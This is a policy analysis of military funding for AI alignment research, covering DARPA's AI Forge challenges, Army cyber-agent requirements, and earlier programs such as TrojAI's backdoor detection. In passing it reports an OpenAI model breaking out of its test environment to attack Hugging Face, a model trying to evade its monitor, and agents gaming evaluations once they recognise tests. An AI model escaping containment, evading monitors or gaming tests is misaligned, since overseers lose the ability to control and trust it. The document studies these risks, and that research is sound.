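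Congress may change the request. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that by August, three of the four House and Senate committees that handle the defense budget had marked it up. The administration asked for part of the money as a one-time package outside the regular appropriations, and CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass massive defense bill* reported doubts about whether Republicans had the votes. *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, describes a shift of nearly $69 billion from the one-time request into regular funding.

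One-time money is a problem for research because it arrives slowly and then stops. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half the defense money in the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after it passed. The $124 million for the test center comes from the same law. The case for military funding of alignment depends heavily on the Pentagon being a patient funder, and a patient funder would put the money in its regular budget.

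### Anthropic's offer of research

In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On February 26, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement arguing that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

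The Pentagon described the dispute differently. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Klare, Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. These arguments were about who decides how the military uses a model and didn't address whether the model was reliable enough or whether joint research would help.

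Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, that cover deployment "for lawful operational use", Vincent reported. In June the White House wrote that principle into NSPM-11's vendor rule, which applies even when a company has safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Many federal agencies were still using Claude in some capacity as the dispute went to federal court, and it remained unresolved in October.

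This episode is weaker evidence against military demand than it first appears. Anthropic made the offer during a contract dispute, while it was refusing the Pentagon's terms. Accepting it could have looked like agreeing that the models weren't ready, which was Anthropic's argument for keeping one of its limits. Neither side published a budget or a research plan, so the Pentagon may have turned down a vague proposal. The Pentagon could also buy the same kind of research from somebody else, and AI Forge is some evidence that it wanted to.

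Still, the Pentagon gave more weight to its supplier's refusal to give up control than to the supplier's admission of its product's weakness and offer to work on it. Other companies could reasonably conclude that accepting the terms of use matters more for winning contracts than reliability research does. NSPM-11 leaves a small opening for companies whose contracts agencies end under its rules, because the permitted reasons for a temporary waiver include "test and evaluation arrangements". Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk is separate, so such a waiver might not be enough in its case.

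### The Army's request for secure agents

The Army's Project Griffin is a better example of a buyer asking for control. In August 2026 the Army published a request for AI agents that would read data from its network sensors and respond to hackers faster than human analysts can. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents* (2026) describes the requirements. The system must keep a complete audit trail of its actions, and administrators must be able to set how confident an agent has to be before it makes a given kind of response. The Army also wants a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions within seconds at the higher levels of response, and an "undo" function that reverses the commands agents have sent to security software.

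This is controllability as NSPM-11 defines it, and vendors have to provide it to get the work. But most of it is ordinary engineering outside the model. A vendor can build the audit trail, the kill switch and the undo function without knowing what objective the agent has learned. These controls are also limited, since the switch only stops actions that are still pending, and undoing a command can't recover data that an intruder copied while the agent had a defense turned off.

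The confidence levels are more likely to require research. Suppose an administrator lets the agent act alone when it is at least 95 percent confident, and it reports 97 percent confidence on 1,000 alerts. If that confidence is accurate, about 30 of its responses will be mistakes. If it is right only 90 percent of the time, about 100 will be. An attacker who learned to raise the agent's confidence could cause many more mistakes, so the Army has a direct interest in adversarial robustness and in models whose reported confidence matches their accuracy.

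Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worried publicly that attacks on AI agents themselves could leave the Army more exposed than before. He also called it a "reality check" that an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and attacked the machine learning company Hugging Face, though nobody had intended it to. He concluded that an adversary who intended such effects could do more, and that the Army had to prepare for that in advance. Sok treated the incident mainly as a warning about enemies. That view is useful for funding security work, but it leaves others to find out why the model did it, which an alignment researcher would want to know first.

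Cost may also discourage oversight. Sok warned vendors that a pilot with inflated costs at the end would be a problem. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so having a second model read everything the agent does could roughly double the bill if both models cost the same per token. A vendor trying to keep costs down would be tempted to monitor only a sample of the agent's work, unless the Army required full monitoring.

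### Demand in Britain and China

Britain has more detailed rules. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that applies across British defense. It builds on five principles from 2022, one of which is reliability, and requires project teams to assess and manage a system's risks throughout its life. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for compliance. A rule like this can lead to research funding if a team can't use existing methods to show that its system is dependable. But the directive provides no research money, and each project has to fund its own compliance. The British government's best-known support for alignment research comes from AISI, which belongs to the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

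Chinese officials and military writers also say they want control. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government called for keeping weapon systems under human control and ensuring that people can suspend them at any time. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defense experts worried about whether they could trust AI systems in war. Because the articles describe obstacles to using AI, they are good evidence that Chinese experts see a need for trustworthy systems, but they don't show what the military spends on them. The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, is also ambiguous. In the common phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", it refers to technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off. Money for controllable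 AI in that sense could go to domestic chips and software instead of alignment.

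## What AI Forge asks researchers to do

DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced AI Forge on June 1, 2026, to pay universities for research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. "Control" here refers to what AI systems do, not to who makes the chips. The program carries out a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan, so it is the most direct test so far of the argument that military demand will fund alignment research. If supporters of that argument are right, a good part of the program should be about misalignment, and the money should reach people who can work on it.

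### How a project gets approved

DARPA's *AI Forge*, the main guide for applicants, lists 15 research challenges and presents them as the consensus of a January 2026 workshop. Eight frontier AI companies attended, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan, and it plans to update the list every six months.

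The agencies that would use the results therefore helped choose the problems, as one would expect if their needs were attracting the funding. But the companies whose models are being studied also helped choose them, and they had a reason to suggest work they wanted someone else to pay for.

Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, described how it is organized in an August talk, *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026). A Governing Council, which DARPA leads and NSF co-leads, provides the base funding and approves projects. One advisory board represents the AI companies and another represents the national security agencies. The companies are to contribute computing power and credits for using their models in return for early software releases and a pool of potential recruits. The agencies contribute problems and use cases in return for demonstrations and prototypes. In Marge's slides,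 the companies' board also appears to help select projects, which could keep the research relevant to the newest models but could also favor projects the companies find convenient.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the program. According to *About AI Forge*, on the program website run by the contractor GovSignals, a university team sends Riverside an abstract of up to five pages. The Governing Council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and chooses the winners. Riverside then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university for a "Project Venture", which lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

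The site lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command, but not what each contributes. Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that one sponsor, the Chief Digital and AI Office, became the Super Intelligence Office in November. A project the Army paid for out of its own budget would be stronger evidence of a buyer's demand than a grant from DARPA, because DARPA's job is to fund risky research.

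### What the 15 challenges are about

The table below sorts the challenges by the kind of failure DARPA emphasizes. A challenge counts as "misalignment" if DARPA names a wrong or drifting objective as part of the problem, and as "attack" if somebody is trying to make the system fail. "Reliability" covers other errors and the records needed to trace them. A challenge is borderline if the research could help against misalignment, but DARPA describes the failure so broadly that a team could do the work without addressing misalignment.

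| Challenge | DARPA's wording | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability 1: causes of model behavior | "which internal mechanisms cause a decision" | Borderline |
| Interpretability 2: failures after many steps | "fails only after a long sequence of interactions" | Reliability |
| Interpretability 3: automated explanations | "fluent but unfaithful narratives" | Reliability |
| Interpretability 4: understanding agents | "goal formation, planning, tool use, and memory updates" | Borderline |
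| Interpretability 5: evaluating AI scientists | "correct, reproducible, and trustworthy" | Reliability |
| Control 1: verifiable steerability | "goal misgeneralization" | Misalignment |
| Control 2: tracking where components came from | "What has changed since the last version?" | Reliability |
| Control 3: containing agents | "the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent" | Misalignment |
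| Control 4: correcting agents in operation | "when an agent deviates from operator intent" | Borderline |
| Control 5: predictive evaluation | "probe for deception and goal drift" | Misalignment |
| Robustness 1: compromised training data | "data poisoning and backdoor attacks" | Attack |
| Robustness 2: adaptive adversaries | "adaptive, AI-enabled adversaries" | Attack |
| Robustness 3: groups of agents | "subverted by an adversary" | Attack |
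| Robustness 4: systems that keep learning | "adversarial manipulation" | Attack |
| Robustness 5: measuring robustness | "performance under adaptive attack" | Attack |

By this count, 3 of the 15 challenges are about misalignment, or 6 with the borderline cases. Outside attack is the largest category, with 5, which fits Congress's emphasis on foreign sabotage. But the program does include misalignment, contrary to the skeptics' prediction that a military buyer would leave it out. DARPA uses the researchers' own vocabulary and treats a wrong objective as a different problem from a software bug.

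### The three challenges on misalignment

The first control challenge concerns what DARPA calls "failures of intent". Some come from training a model on a goal that doesn't capture what people wanted, as with the robotic arm that learned to look as if it was grasping. Others come from goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun. DARPA wants models that pursue the intended outcome, along with tests that give stakeholders evidence that they do.

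DARPA's definition of goal misgeneralization is slightly inaccurate, though. It describes a learned capability that works in training and then fails badly in a new situation. In CoinRun, the agent kept its capabilities but pursued the wrong goal. A team could satisfy DARPA's description by making a model more competent in unfamiliar conditions, which researchers would call robustness.

DARPA's preferred remedy has a similar weakness. DARPA wants models to recognize the limits of their competence and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. This would help with a model that can detect its own lack of skill. But the CoinRun agent had no sign that anything was wrong, since running right had always earned the reward. To ask at the right moment, it would have needed to detect that its training fit two different goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, and that the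 two were no longer in the same place. A project on that kind of uncertainty would be alignment research, while one on ordinary confidence estimates would be useful mostly for reliability.

In the third control challenge, DARPA asks researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy and to limit the harm it can do. Its examples are an automated scientist that goes rogue and an agent that handles data at several classification levels and might leak it. DARPA cites internal misalignment as a basic reason not to trust an agent. As with the control evaluations that Apollo Research proposes, a team could succeed at this challenge without learning why an agent has the wrong objective or how to give it a better one. Researchers who want some protection before anyone solves those problems would still value the work.

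The fifth control challenge is the strongest point in the supporters' case. DARPA complains that today's benchmarks don't credibly predict real performance and that capable agents can game them once they learn they are being tested. It wants evaluations that test for deception and goal drift and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes instead of average performance.

The main weakness in the proposal to write misalignment into requirements was that a procurement contract is unlikely to pay for inventing such a test. A research program can pay for it, and the effect on procurement could be much larger than the grant. The logistics buyer had a reason to pay for removing hidden risk once a test revealed it, so even a small program could matter if it produced a test that vendors couldn't easily train their models to pass.

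### The other twelve

The first interpretability challenge could contribute as much to alignment as any of the three above. DARPA wants operators to be able to predict and audit a model's behavior from its internal mechanisms. Such a method might expose a hidden objective, much as Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 showed that evaluation awareness contributed to the model's good behavior. It might equally well explain why a model misreads blurry photographs. DARPA mentions both accountability and debugging as uses, so a team could choose either kind of problem.

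Limited access to models may restrict what such a team can do. According to GovSignals, the program supports research through the cloud in the first cycle, and applicants estimate the computing power or model credits they need. Credits normally cover a model's answers but not its weights or internal activity. Unless a company offers more, researchers who want to look inside a model will probably have to study one whose weights anyone can download and hope that the results carry over to the models the Pentagon uses. The second interpretability challenge avoids this problem because DARPA wants methods that work without access to a model's internals.

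The fourth interpretability challenge is to explain why an agent took a whole sequence of actions, including how it formed its goals. DARPA suggests tracing abnormal behavior back to a particular training process. Other researchers did something close to this after CoinRun, when they found which change in training fixed the agent. The fourth control challenge is to correct an agent while it works, whatever made it go wrong. This would help whether the agent had the wrong objective or had misunderstood an order.

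The fifth interpretability challenge, which fits oddly in its group, is to find ways for people to check the results of AI systems that do science at a level beyond human experts. This is the long-standing alignment problem of scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system whose work the supervisor can't fully judge. But DARPA also says it wants to advance the systems themselves, so a project could end up making AI scientists more capable. Erwin Gianchandani, the NSF official responsible for its part in the program, welcomed that prospect in NSF's announcement, predicting that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". Critics who worry about safety research that mainly improves capabilities could reasonably cite this challenge as an example.

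The fourth challenge in the robustness group concerns systems that keep learning after deployment, which gives an enemy a way to corrupt them gradually. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of such learning outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to deal with the vulnerabilities. Widder and colleagues found the same pattern in older Pentagon calls and named it "one small problem". Researchers who think nobody should field a continually learning weapon can apply to make one more secure, but DARPA doesn't invite them to argue against building it.

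The first robustness challenge overlaps with alignment because a backdoor planted through poisoned training data works much like the trigger in Anthropic's sleeper agents. DARPA asks for tests that detect a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the poisoned data. These tests might also catch hidden behavior that no adversary planted, but such behavior might lack the sharp trigger that makes a backdoor recognizable.

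DARPA also asks for safety with little loss of performance. In the third and fourth control challenges, it asks for containment and correction that don't degrade the mission, though it acknowledges in the third that some trade-off is likely. A method that made an agent much more honest but somewhat slower might therefore compare poorly with one that improved honesty less but didn't reduce performance.

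None of the 15 challenges involves studying how common misalignment is in current models or how it changes as models improve. The research agenda of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, does include what misalignment is and how much of it exists today. DARPA starts from systems that somebody wants to field, which keeps the research practical but makes AI Forge an unlikely source of money for finding out whether the military should want a given kind of system at all.

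### The second cycle

DARPA has since reduced the list to nine challenges and added a fourth research area, assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives only a short title for each challenge and a guiding question for each area, so any sorting of the challenges is rougher than for the first cycle.

| Area | Challenges in the second cycle | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
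| Interpretability | Predict emerging failure; establish causal accountability | Borderline |
| Control | Enforce authorized bounds; verify steerability as objectives and conditions change; control autonomous research and experimentation | Mostly misalignment |
| Adversarial robustness | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries; keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption | Attack |
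| Assurance | Verify scientific results from AI that exceeds human expertise; maintain mission assurance over time | Reliability |

Robustness now accounts for 2 of the 9 challenges, down from 5 of 15, while control still accounts for a third. The most interesting change is the separate challenge on controlling AI systems that do research autonomously. The first cycle had a challenge on checking such systems' results, but DARPA mentioned controlling them only as an example under containment. Researchers who fear a takeover by AI worry particularly about systems that do AI research, because a misaligned one could pass its objectives on to its successors or weaken the tests meant to catch it. The challenge's title covers other research too, so a project on an automated chemistry laboratory might also qualify.

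The steerability challenge now emphasizes changing objectives. A commander who redirects an agent mid-mission needs it to drop the old objective and take up the new one. Alignment researchers have long worried about systems that resist such changes, so they and commanders want nearly the same thing here. The research would do little, however, for someone who wants a model to refuse an unlawful new objective.

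Assurance, by contrast, is more about narrow reliability. The guiding question includes how to justify continued trust in a system "for a particular mission", much like accrediting a model for one use at a time. But that assurance must also hold as conditions change, and a complete answer would have to address a model that behaves differently after testing ends.

### Who can apply

Only U.S. universities and military academies can lead a project. GovSignals sets out the other main rules for the first cycle:

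- Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, with a signed endorsement from its administration.
- The lead researcher must spend at least 20 percent of their working time on the project.
- Lead and co-lead researchers must be U.S. citizens or permanent residents.
- Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0.

Under these rules, independent alignment groups such as Apollo Research and AE Studio can't submit an abstract or lead a project. They could join a university's project as subcontractors, consultants or industry partners if Riverside approved, but the university would control the proposal, and their share would come out of the same capped budget. National laboratories and federally funded research centers can't take part even as subcontractors.

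The limit of one abstract per university also restricts those with several strong groups. If Berkeley has three good proposals on interpretability, control and robustness, it has to choose one. If a university sends more than one, Riverside evaluates only the first that meets the requirements. Scholars at another university can join as co-leads, which softens the limit, but researchers with an unusual idea still have to persuade colleagues and administrators before DARPA sees it. An internal competition seems a poor way to find the neglected ideas that Rosenblatt hoped defense money would support.

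The citizenship rule allows a researcher on an H-1B work visa to be a technical lead, but not a lead or co-lead investigator. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, has to file extra paperwork and get approval before the pitch stage. A team that depends on foreign doctoral students may decide that a foundation grant is less trouble.

The licensing rule is much better for alignment researchers. DARPA told universities in its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), not to respond if they couldn't agree to share intellectual property. Anyone could use the results under a license like Apache 2.0, including civilian companies and researchers who would never take military money. This allows more spillover than the government's standard test methods for AI, which may be classified. But open licensing creates a problem for evaluation, because a developer can train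 a model on a published test. Researchers could publish the method and keep some test cases private, if the program let them.

Openness may also make tests less realistic. Projects have to qualify as fundamental research, while CNAS wants evaluations that closely imitate national security systems. Marge promises "operationally-relevant data" in the slides, but a university can publish a test built on such data only if the data are safe to release. The June request included a question about whether universities could handle classified research, so DARPA may be considering projects that fewer people would read about.

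### How much money there is

As of early December 2026, DARPA's program page lists no total budget or awards. In late August, the program's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results.

In June, DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year, with projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle then capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries, overhead and subcontracts. The program pays for computing separately, so a project that needs a lot of it could be worth considerably more.

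DARPA expects a new call about every six months. As an illustration, ten awards at the cap in each of two cycles would cost $30 million a year, though ten is probably more than DARPA meant by "several". The table shows what different numbers of awards would imply if the projects were spread evenly over the first cycle's 15 challenges.

| Awards a year | Total at the cap | For the 3 misalignment challenges | Including the 3 borderline ones |
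|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| 10 | $15 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| 20 | $30 million | $6 million | $12 million |

Even the highest total would be about 0.6 percent of the $5.039 billion that the president requested for DARPA in fiscal 2027. At the lowest total, a single project would cover all the work on the three challenges that mention misalignment. The projects are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because the council could choose mostly control projects or none.

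Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI Forge, sees the program as a sign that the administration understands why AI assurance matters for national security, and says Congress must now build on it. The choice of problems supports that view, but until DARPA publishes some awards, it is hard to say how much the administration will pay to solve them.

### Do these problems lack commercial payoff?

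DARPA justifies the program by arguing that its challenges "lack immediate commercial payoff", so private industry underfunds them. Marge's slides contain a stronger claim, that the market won't solve them by itself. Neither the guide nor the slides give a figure for what companies spend on these problems.

The claim is convincing for some of the work. Few commercial customers need an agent that moves between classification levels, or a group of agents that can complete its mission after an enemy has taken over several of them. But the claim is weak for much of the rest, because a hospital or bank that uses AI agents also wants to trace their mistakes, correct them quickly and know whether a test predicts how they will behave. A year before the launch, Kraprayoon (2025) argued in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that the public and private sectors both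 need confidence that AI tools are reliable and secure. An OpenAI model has since broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, so containment concerns AI companies as well as the military.

The word "immediate" makes the argument partly right, because competing companies tend to put off problems that won't matter for years. A company may also hope that a rival will pay for the research first, particularly if the results will be public. DARPA calls the work "pre-competitive," meaning research that rivals can share before they compete on products. A public funder has good reason to support such research whether or not anyone wants to use it in war.

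DARPA's plan also depends on some commercial interest, because the agency hopes to reduce the risk of these research directions enough for frontier companies to invest in them. If solving these problems were never profitable, the companies would have no reason to continue after a 12-month project ended, and the Pentagon would have to keep funding the work or require the results in its contracts. In its June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA hypothesizes that the research can speed up adoption of AI by industry and government. Faster adoption is good for safety if the research removes the risks that were holding buyers back, but if it only reassures buyers, they will use systems that still have those risks.

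### Whether a year is long enough

Marge argues that projects should be short because AI moves too fast for the Pentagon's usual multiyear contracts. The models a three-year project set out to study would be obsolete well before it finished. Short awards also let DARPA drop a bad idea cheaply and revise its challenges when the technology changes. It has already revised them once.

A year is enough for some useful alignment research. A team could build a small system that learns the wrong goal, test a way of detecting this, and publish the code. It could also try an existing interpretability method on a larger model. Either project would suit a doctoral student and a postdoc whose supervisor gives it one day a week.

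Building a science of what causes model behavior will take much longer, and so will showing that a test predicts rare failures. Suppose a team developed a test to distinguish logistics agents with a 1.5 percent yearly risk of serious failure from those with a 0.5 percent risk. If the team then watched 100 agents of each kind for a year, it would expect about 1.5 failures in the first group and 0.5 in the second, too few to show whether the test worked. The team could plant known faults in agents and see whether the test found them, but that would show only that the test detects the kinds of faults the researchers thought of.

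The demonstration at the end of each project adds to the pressure for quick results. A team with 12 months to impress the Governing Council has good reason to pick something that will look finished. A tool that displays an agent's plans makes a better demonstration than evidence that a popular evaluation method doesn't work, though that evidence might be worth more to a buyer about to rely on the method.

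DARPA and NSF can both fund larger projects. For LINC, an earlier program on control systems that adapt in real time, DARPA planned up to $24 million for one technical area over three phases. *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) reports that the NSF directorate Gianchandani leads also houses X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative for big scientific bets. AI Forge teams can apply again in later cycles, but their ideas have to fit the challenges DARPA has published by then. In the second cycle, a team working on causal interpretability would have found a related challenge, but one working on training data compromise would have had to present its research as part of something broader. The supporters' case relies on a military funder that will wait years for results. DARPA could come closer to that by funding the best projects for a second and third year without making them compete again.

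## How far military AI research has carried over to general systems

AI Forge is too new to show whether defense-funded research helps with misaligned general systems. Earlier programs are better evidence, because DARPA began funding work on understandable AI in 2016 and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, soon followed. The assumptions researchers made in each program largely determine whether their results apply to a frontier model whose objectives nobody knows.

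| Program | Problem it addresses | What the researchers take as given |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (DARPA) | Users misjudge an AI system | A task with a score |
| GARD (DARPA) | Inputs designed to deceive a model | An attacker |
| SABER (DARPA) | Attacks on battlefield AI | An attacker and a target system |
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | Unsafe behavior by machines that learn | A definition of safe behavior |
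| AIQ (DARPA) | Unpredictable performance of generative AI | A definition of good performance |
| CLARA (DARPA) | Machine learning that is hard to verify | Rules written in logic |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | Harmful behavior planted in a model | An attacker, usually with a trigger |

### Explanations that help people use AI

DARPA wanted its Explainable AI program to produce systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage", according to *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), an analysis of many studies. The word "appropriately" matters because a user who trusts a faulty system too much may be worse off than one who ignores it.

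*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes how one team tested its explanations of an AI helper in the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers compared how people did alone, with the helper, and with the helper after seeing explanations of its behavior. Participants chose when to rely on the helper, so they had reason to learn its weaknesses. They could select any of its actions on a timeline for analysis. The researchers recorded how well people played and what they believed about the AI.

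The task had to be hard enough for a helper to be useful, but simple enough for the team to train one. The team also had to explain technical systems to people who don't build them.

A study like this can show that an explanation helps someone use an AI system, but not that the explanation is true. Suppose someone told a user of the CoinRun agent that it was heading for the coin. On the training levels, the user would predict its behavior perfectly and trust it more, even though the explanation was wrong about its goal. Alignment researchers need explanations that are right about the goal. DARPA now seems to want this too, since it is asking through AI Forge for ways to avoid explanations that are fluent but unfaithful.

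The study's design is more useful for frontier models than its explanations are. An interpretability tool helps an officer only if it improves the officer's decisions, and a before-and-after comparison could test whether it does.

### Testing AI against attackers

Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make a model misread it. DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program in early 2019. *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021) reports that the program's goals were to measure such changes and defend models against several kinds of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that it produced a virtual testbed, a toolbox and a benchmark dataset for finding weaknesses and defenses.

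Methods of testing probably carry over better than individual defenses. A defense designed for photographs may do nothing for a language model, but trying several attacks on every proposed defense is just as useful when the defense is meant to stop jailbreaks.

Attack methods can also reveal misalignment when there is no attacker. If someone had searched for the coin positions that made the CoinRun agent fail most often, the wrong goal would soon have been obvious. That search works because a computer can check whether the agent got the coin. But an expert might need hours to decide whether a military plan reveals a wrong objective, so a similar search would take far longer.

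SABER, which DARPA opened to proposals in 2025, is more realistic than GARD but further from frontier models. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA worried that these results might not hold in real operations, so SABER pays for a red team to attack the AI in ground and air vehicles.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes red-team exercises that each last at least a week. The team can poison training data, put printed patches where a vehicle's cameras will see them, or use hacking and electronic warfare to reach the AI. DARPA varies how much the team knows about its target and scores the team on how much it degrades the vehicle and the human supervisor's decisions.

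DARPA told a prospective bidder that language models and other foundation models were out of scope for SABER. The targets are small models for tasks such as recognizing objects. DARPA also said that SABER would assess vulnerabilities but was "not interested in defense", although the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' operators. Participants in the exercises need a secret clearance, and DARPA has to approve any publication.

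SABER is close to what the skeptics predict, because it tests whether particular systems survive attack and excludes general models. Alignment researchers could probably use little of it directly. DARPA said that experience in red-teaming language models might be relevant, though, so expertise may pass from work on general systems to the military.

### Mathematical guarantees

Assured Autonomy, another DARPA program, dealt with machines that rely on learned components, such as self-driving vehicles. According to *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), researchers used formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets a specification, at the design stage and a monitor to check the machine's behavior during operation.

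The program also funded research on learned components for aircraft, including future air taxis. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much confidence such a component deserves. Suppose a component estimates an aircraft's distance from the center of a runway, and its designers can tolerate an error of two meters. An engineer could estimate the probability that the error stays below two meters and have a pilot take over when that probability gets too low.

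Guarantees are harder to write for alignment because honesty toward a commander can't be defined by a numerical limit like the two meters. A guarantee can also leave out the property that matters. For example, a proof that the CoinRun agent never hits an obstacle would still hold if the agent ran past the coin it was meant to collect.

Runtime monitoring is easier to apply to frontier models, since AI control relies on it too. But Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to get past its monitor when AISI's researchers told it to, something a vehicle's steering software doesn't do.

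DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program studies generative AI, so it is an exception to the complaint that military research covers only narrow systems. DARPA asked for proposals on ways to give mathematical guarantees of performance. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, Shafto said that current evaluation offers "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment." Some teams work on theory, while the software company Kitware leads the testing and is building a toolkit for it, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*. After a year, Shafto was describing promising routes to guarantees, so the theory is probably still at an early stage.

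A standard result in probability shows why such guarantees are hard to give for a model that can recognize tests:

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + *D*

Here *D* measures how much the situations in tests differ from those in use, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they don't overlap at all. Given equal numbers of both, even the best possible judge could correctly tell a test from real use only (1 + *D*)/2 of the time.

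If a model can tell tests from real use 90 percent of the time, *D* must be at least 0.8. If the model fails in 0.1 percent of tests, the lowest limit the formula can set on its failure rate in real use is 80.1 percent. A limit that high is useless to a buyer, even if the model actually behaves perfectly in real use.

CLARA instead changes how the AI system works. Companies commonly add reasoning tools to a language model, but DARPA's *CLARA* criticizes this as a limited way of making the model safe. CLARA's researchers are supposed to combine machine learning and logical reasoning more tightly, so that a proof supports the system's conclusions. DARPA suggests uses in logistics, wargaming, weapons targeting, medicine and law.

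Each CLARA project can receive up to $2 million and has a first phase of 15 months, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. The maximum is higher than AI Forge's first-cycle limit of $1.5 million. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) presents the program as basic research. DARPA (2026) planned to start it on June 22, so it is too early to judge the results.

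CLARA could help with misalignment by checking logistics plans against written rules, such as a rule that no unit may have less than three days' fuel. The check doesn't depend on what produced the plan, so it works even if a misaligned language model wrote it. But it covers only the rules that somebody has written. A misaligned agent could obey all of them and still falsify its delivery records if no rule mentioned the records. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that DARPA expects open-source software from the program, so alignment researchers should be able to try it.

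### TrojAI's search for planted behavior

TrojAI is the program most relevant to alignment, because its researchers looked for harmful behavior that stays hidden in normal use. IARPA started it in 2020 to help protect the AI that intelligence agencies use. Organizations often get models from outside suppliers and can't inspect how they were trained, so the researchers focused on finished models.

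The National Institute of Standards and Technology and other testers prepared sets of models, some clean and some with a planted backdoor. Research teams submitted software to tell them apart, and the testers ran it on models the teams hadn't seen. They scored the results partly by AUC, the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

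*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes weight analysis as one of two main ways to detect a backdoor. This method looks for statistical oddities in a model's learned numbers. It is fast, but its detectors typically learn from examples of clean and tampered models, and they can fail on unfamiliar types. One detector scored 0.99 on a set of image classifiers but only 0.52 on a set of object-detection models.

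Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It takes more computing power but was arguably the more successful method. Its best scores in selected rounds were:

| Type of model | Round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Question-answering models | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning agents | August 2023 | 1.00 |
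| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

One of the programs with a perfect score on language models was BAIT, from a team at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts. BAIT searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. A model with a backdoor has learned to produce a particular sentence, so when given the first word, it tends to continue with the rest, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every possible first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. Across 125 language models, most of which the team trained itself, BAIT averaged a score of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods that the team adapted.

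Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call today's largest models an unsolved security challenge. The test was much easier than the problem agencies face. The test models were small by current standards, their triggers and responses were fixed phrases, and each trigger had to work more than 95 percent of the time. The program left models with more than seven billion parameters for future research, so its results don't show whether detection gets worse as language models grow.

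Detection got worse when triggers were less reliable. The testers took four detectors with perfect scores and ran them on 12 language models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and in the worst case detection was roughly at chance level. Less reliable triggers don't always defeat detection, since in an earlier test on question-answering models they typically lowered scores by less than 0.05. The result is still worrying for alignment, because accidental flaws may not appear every time.

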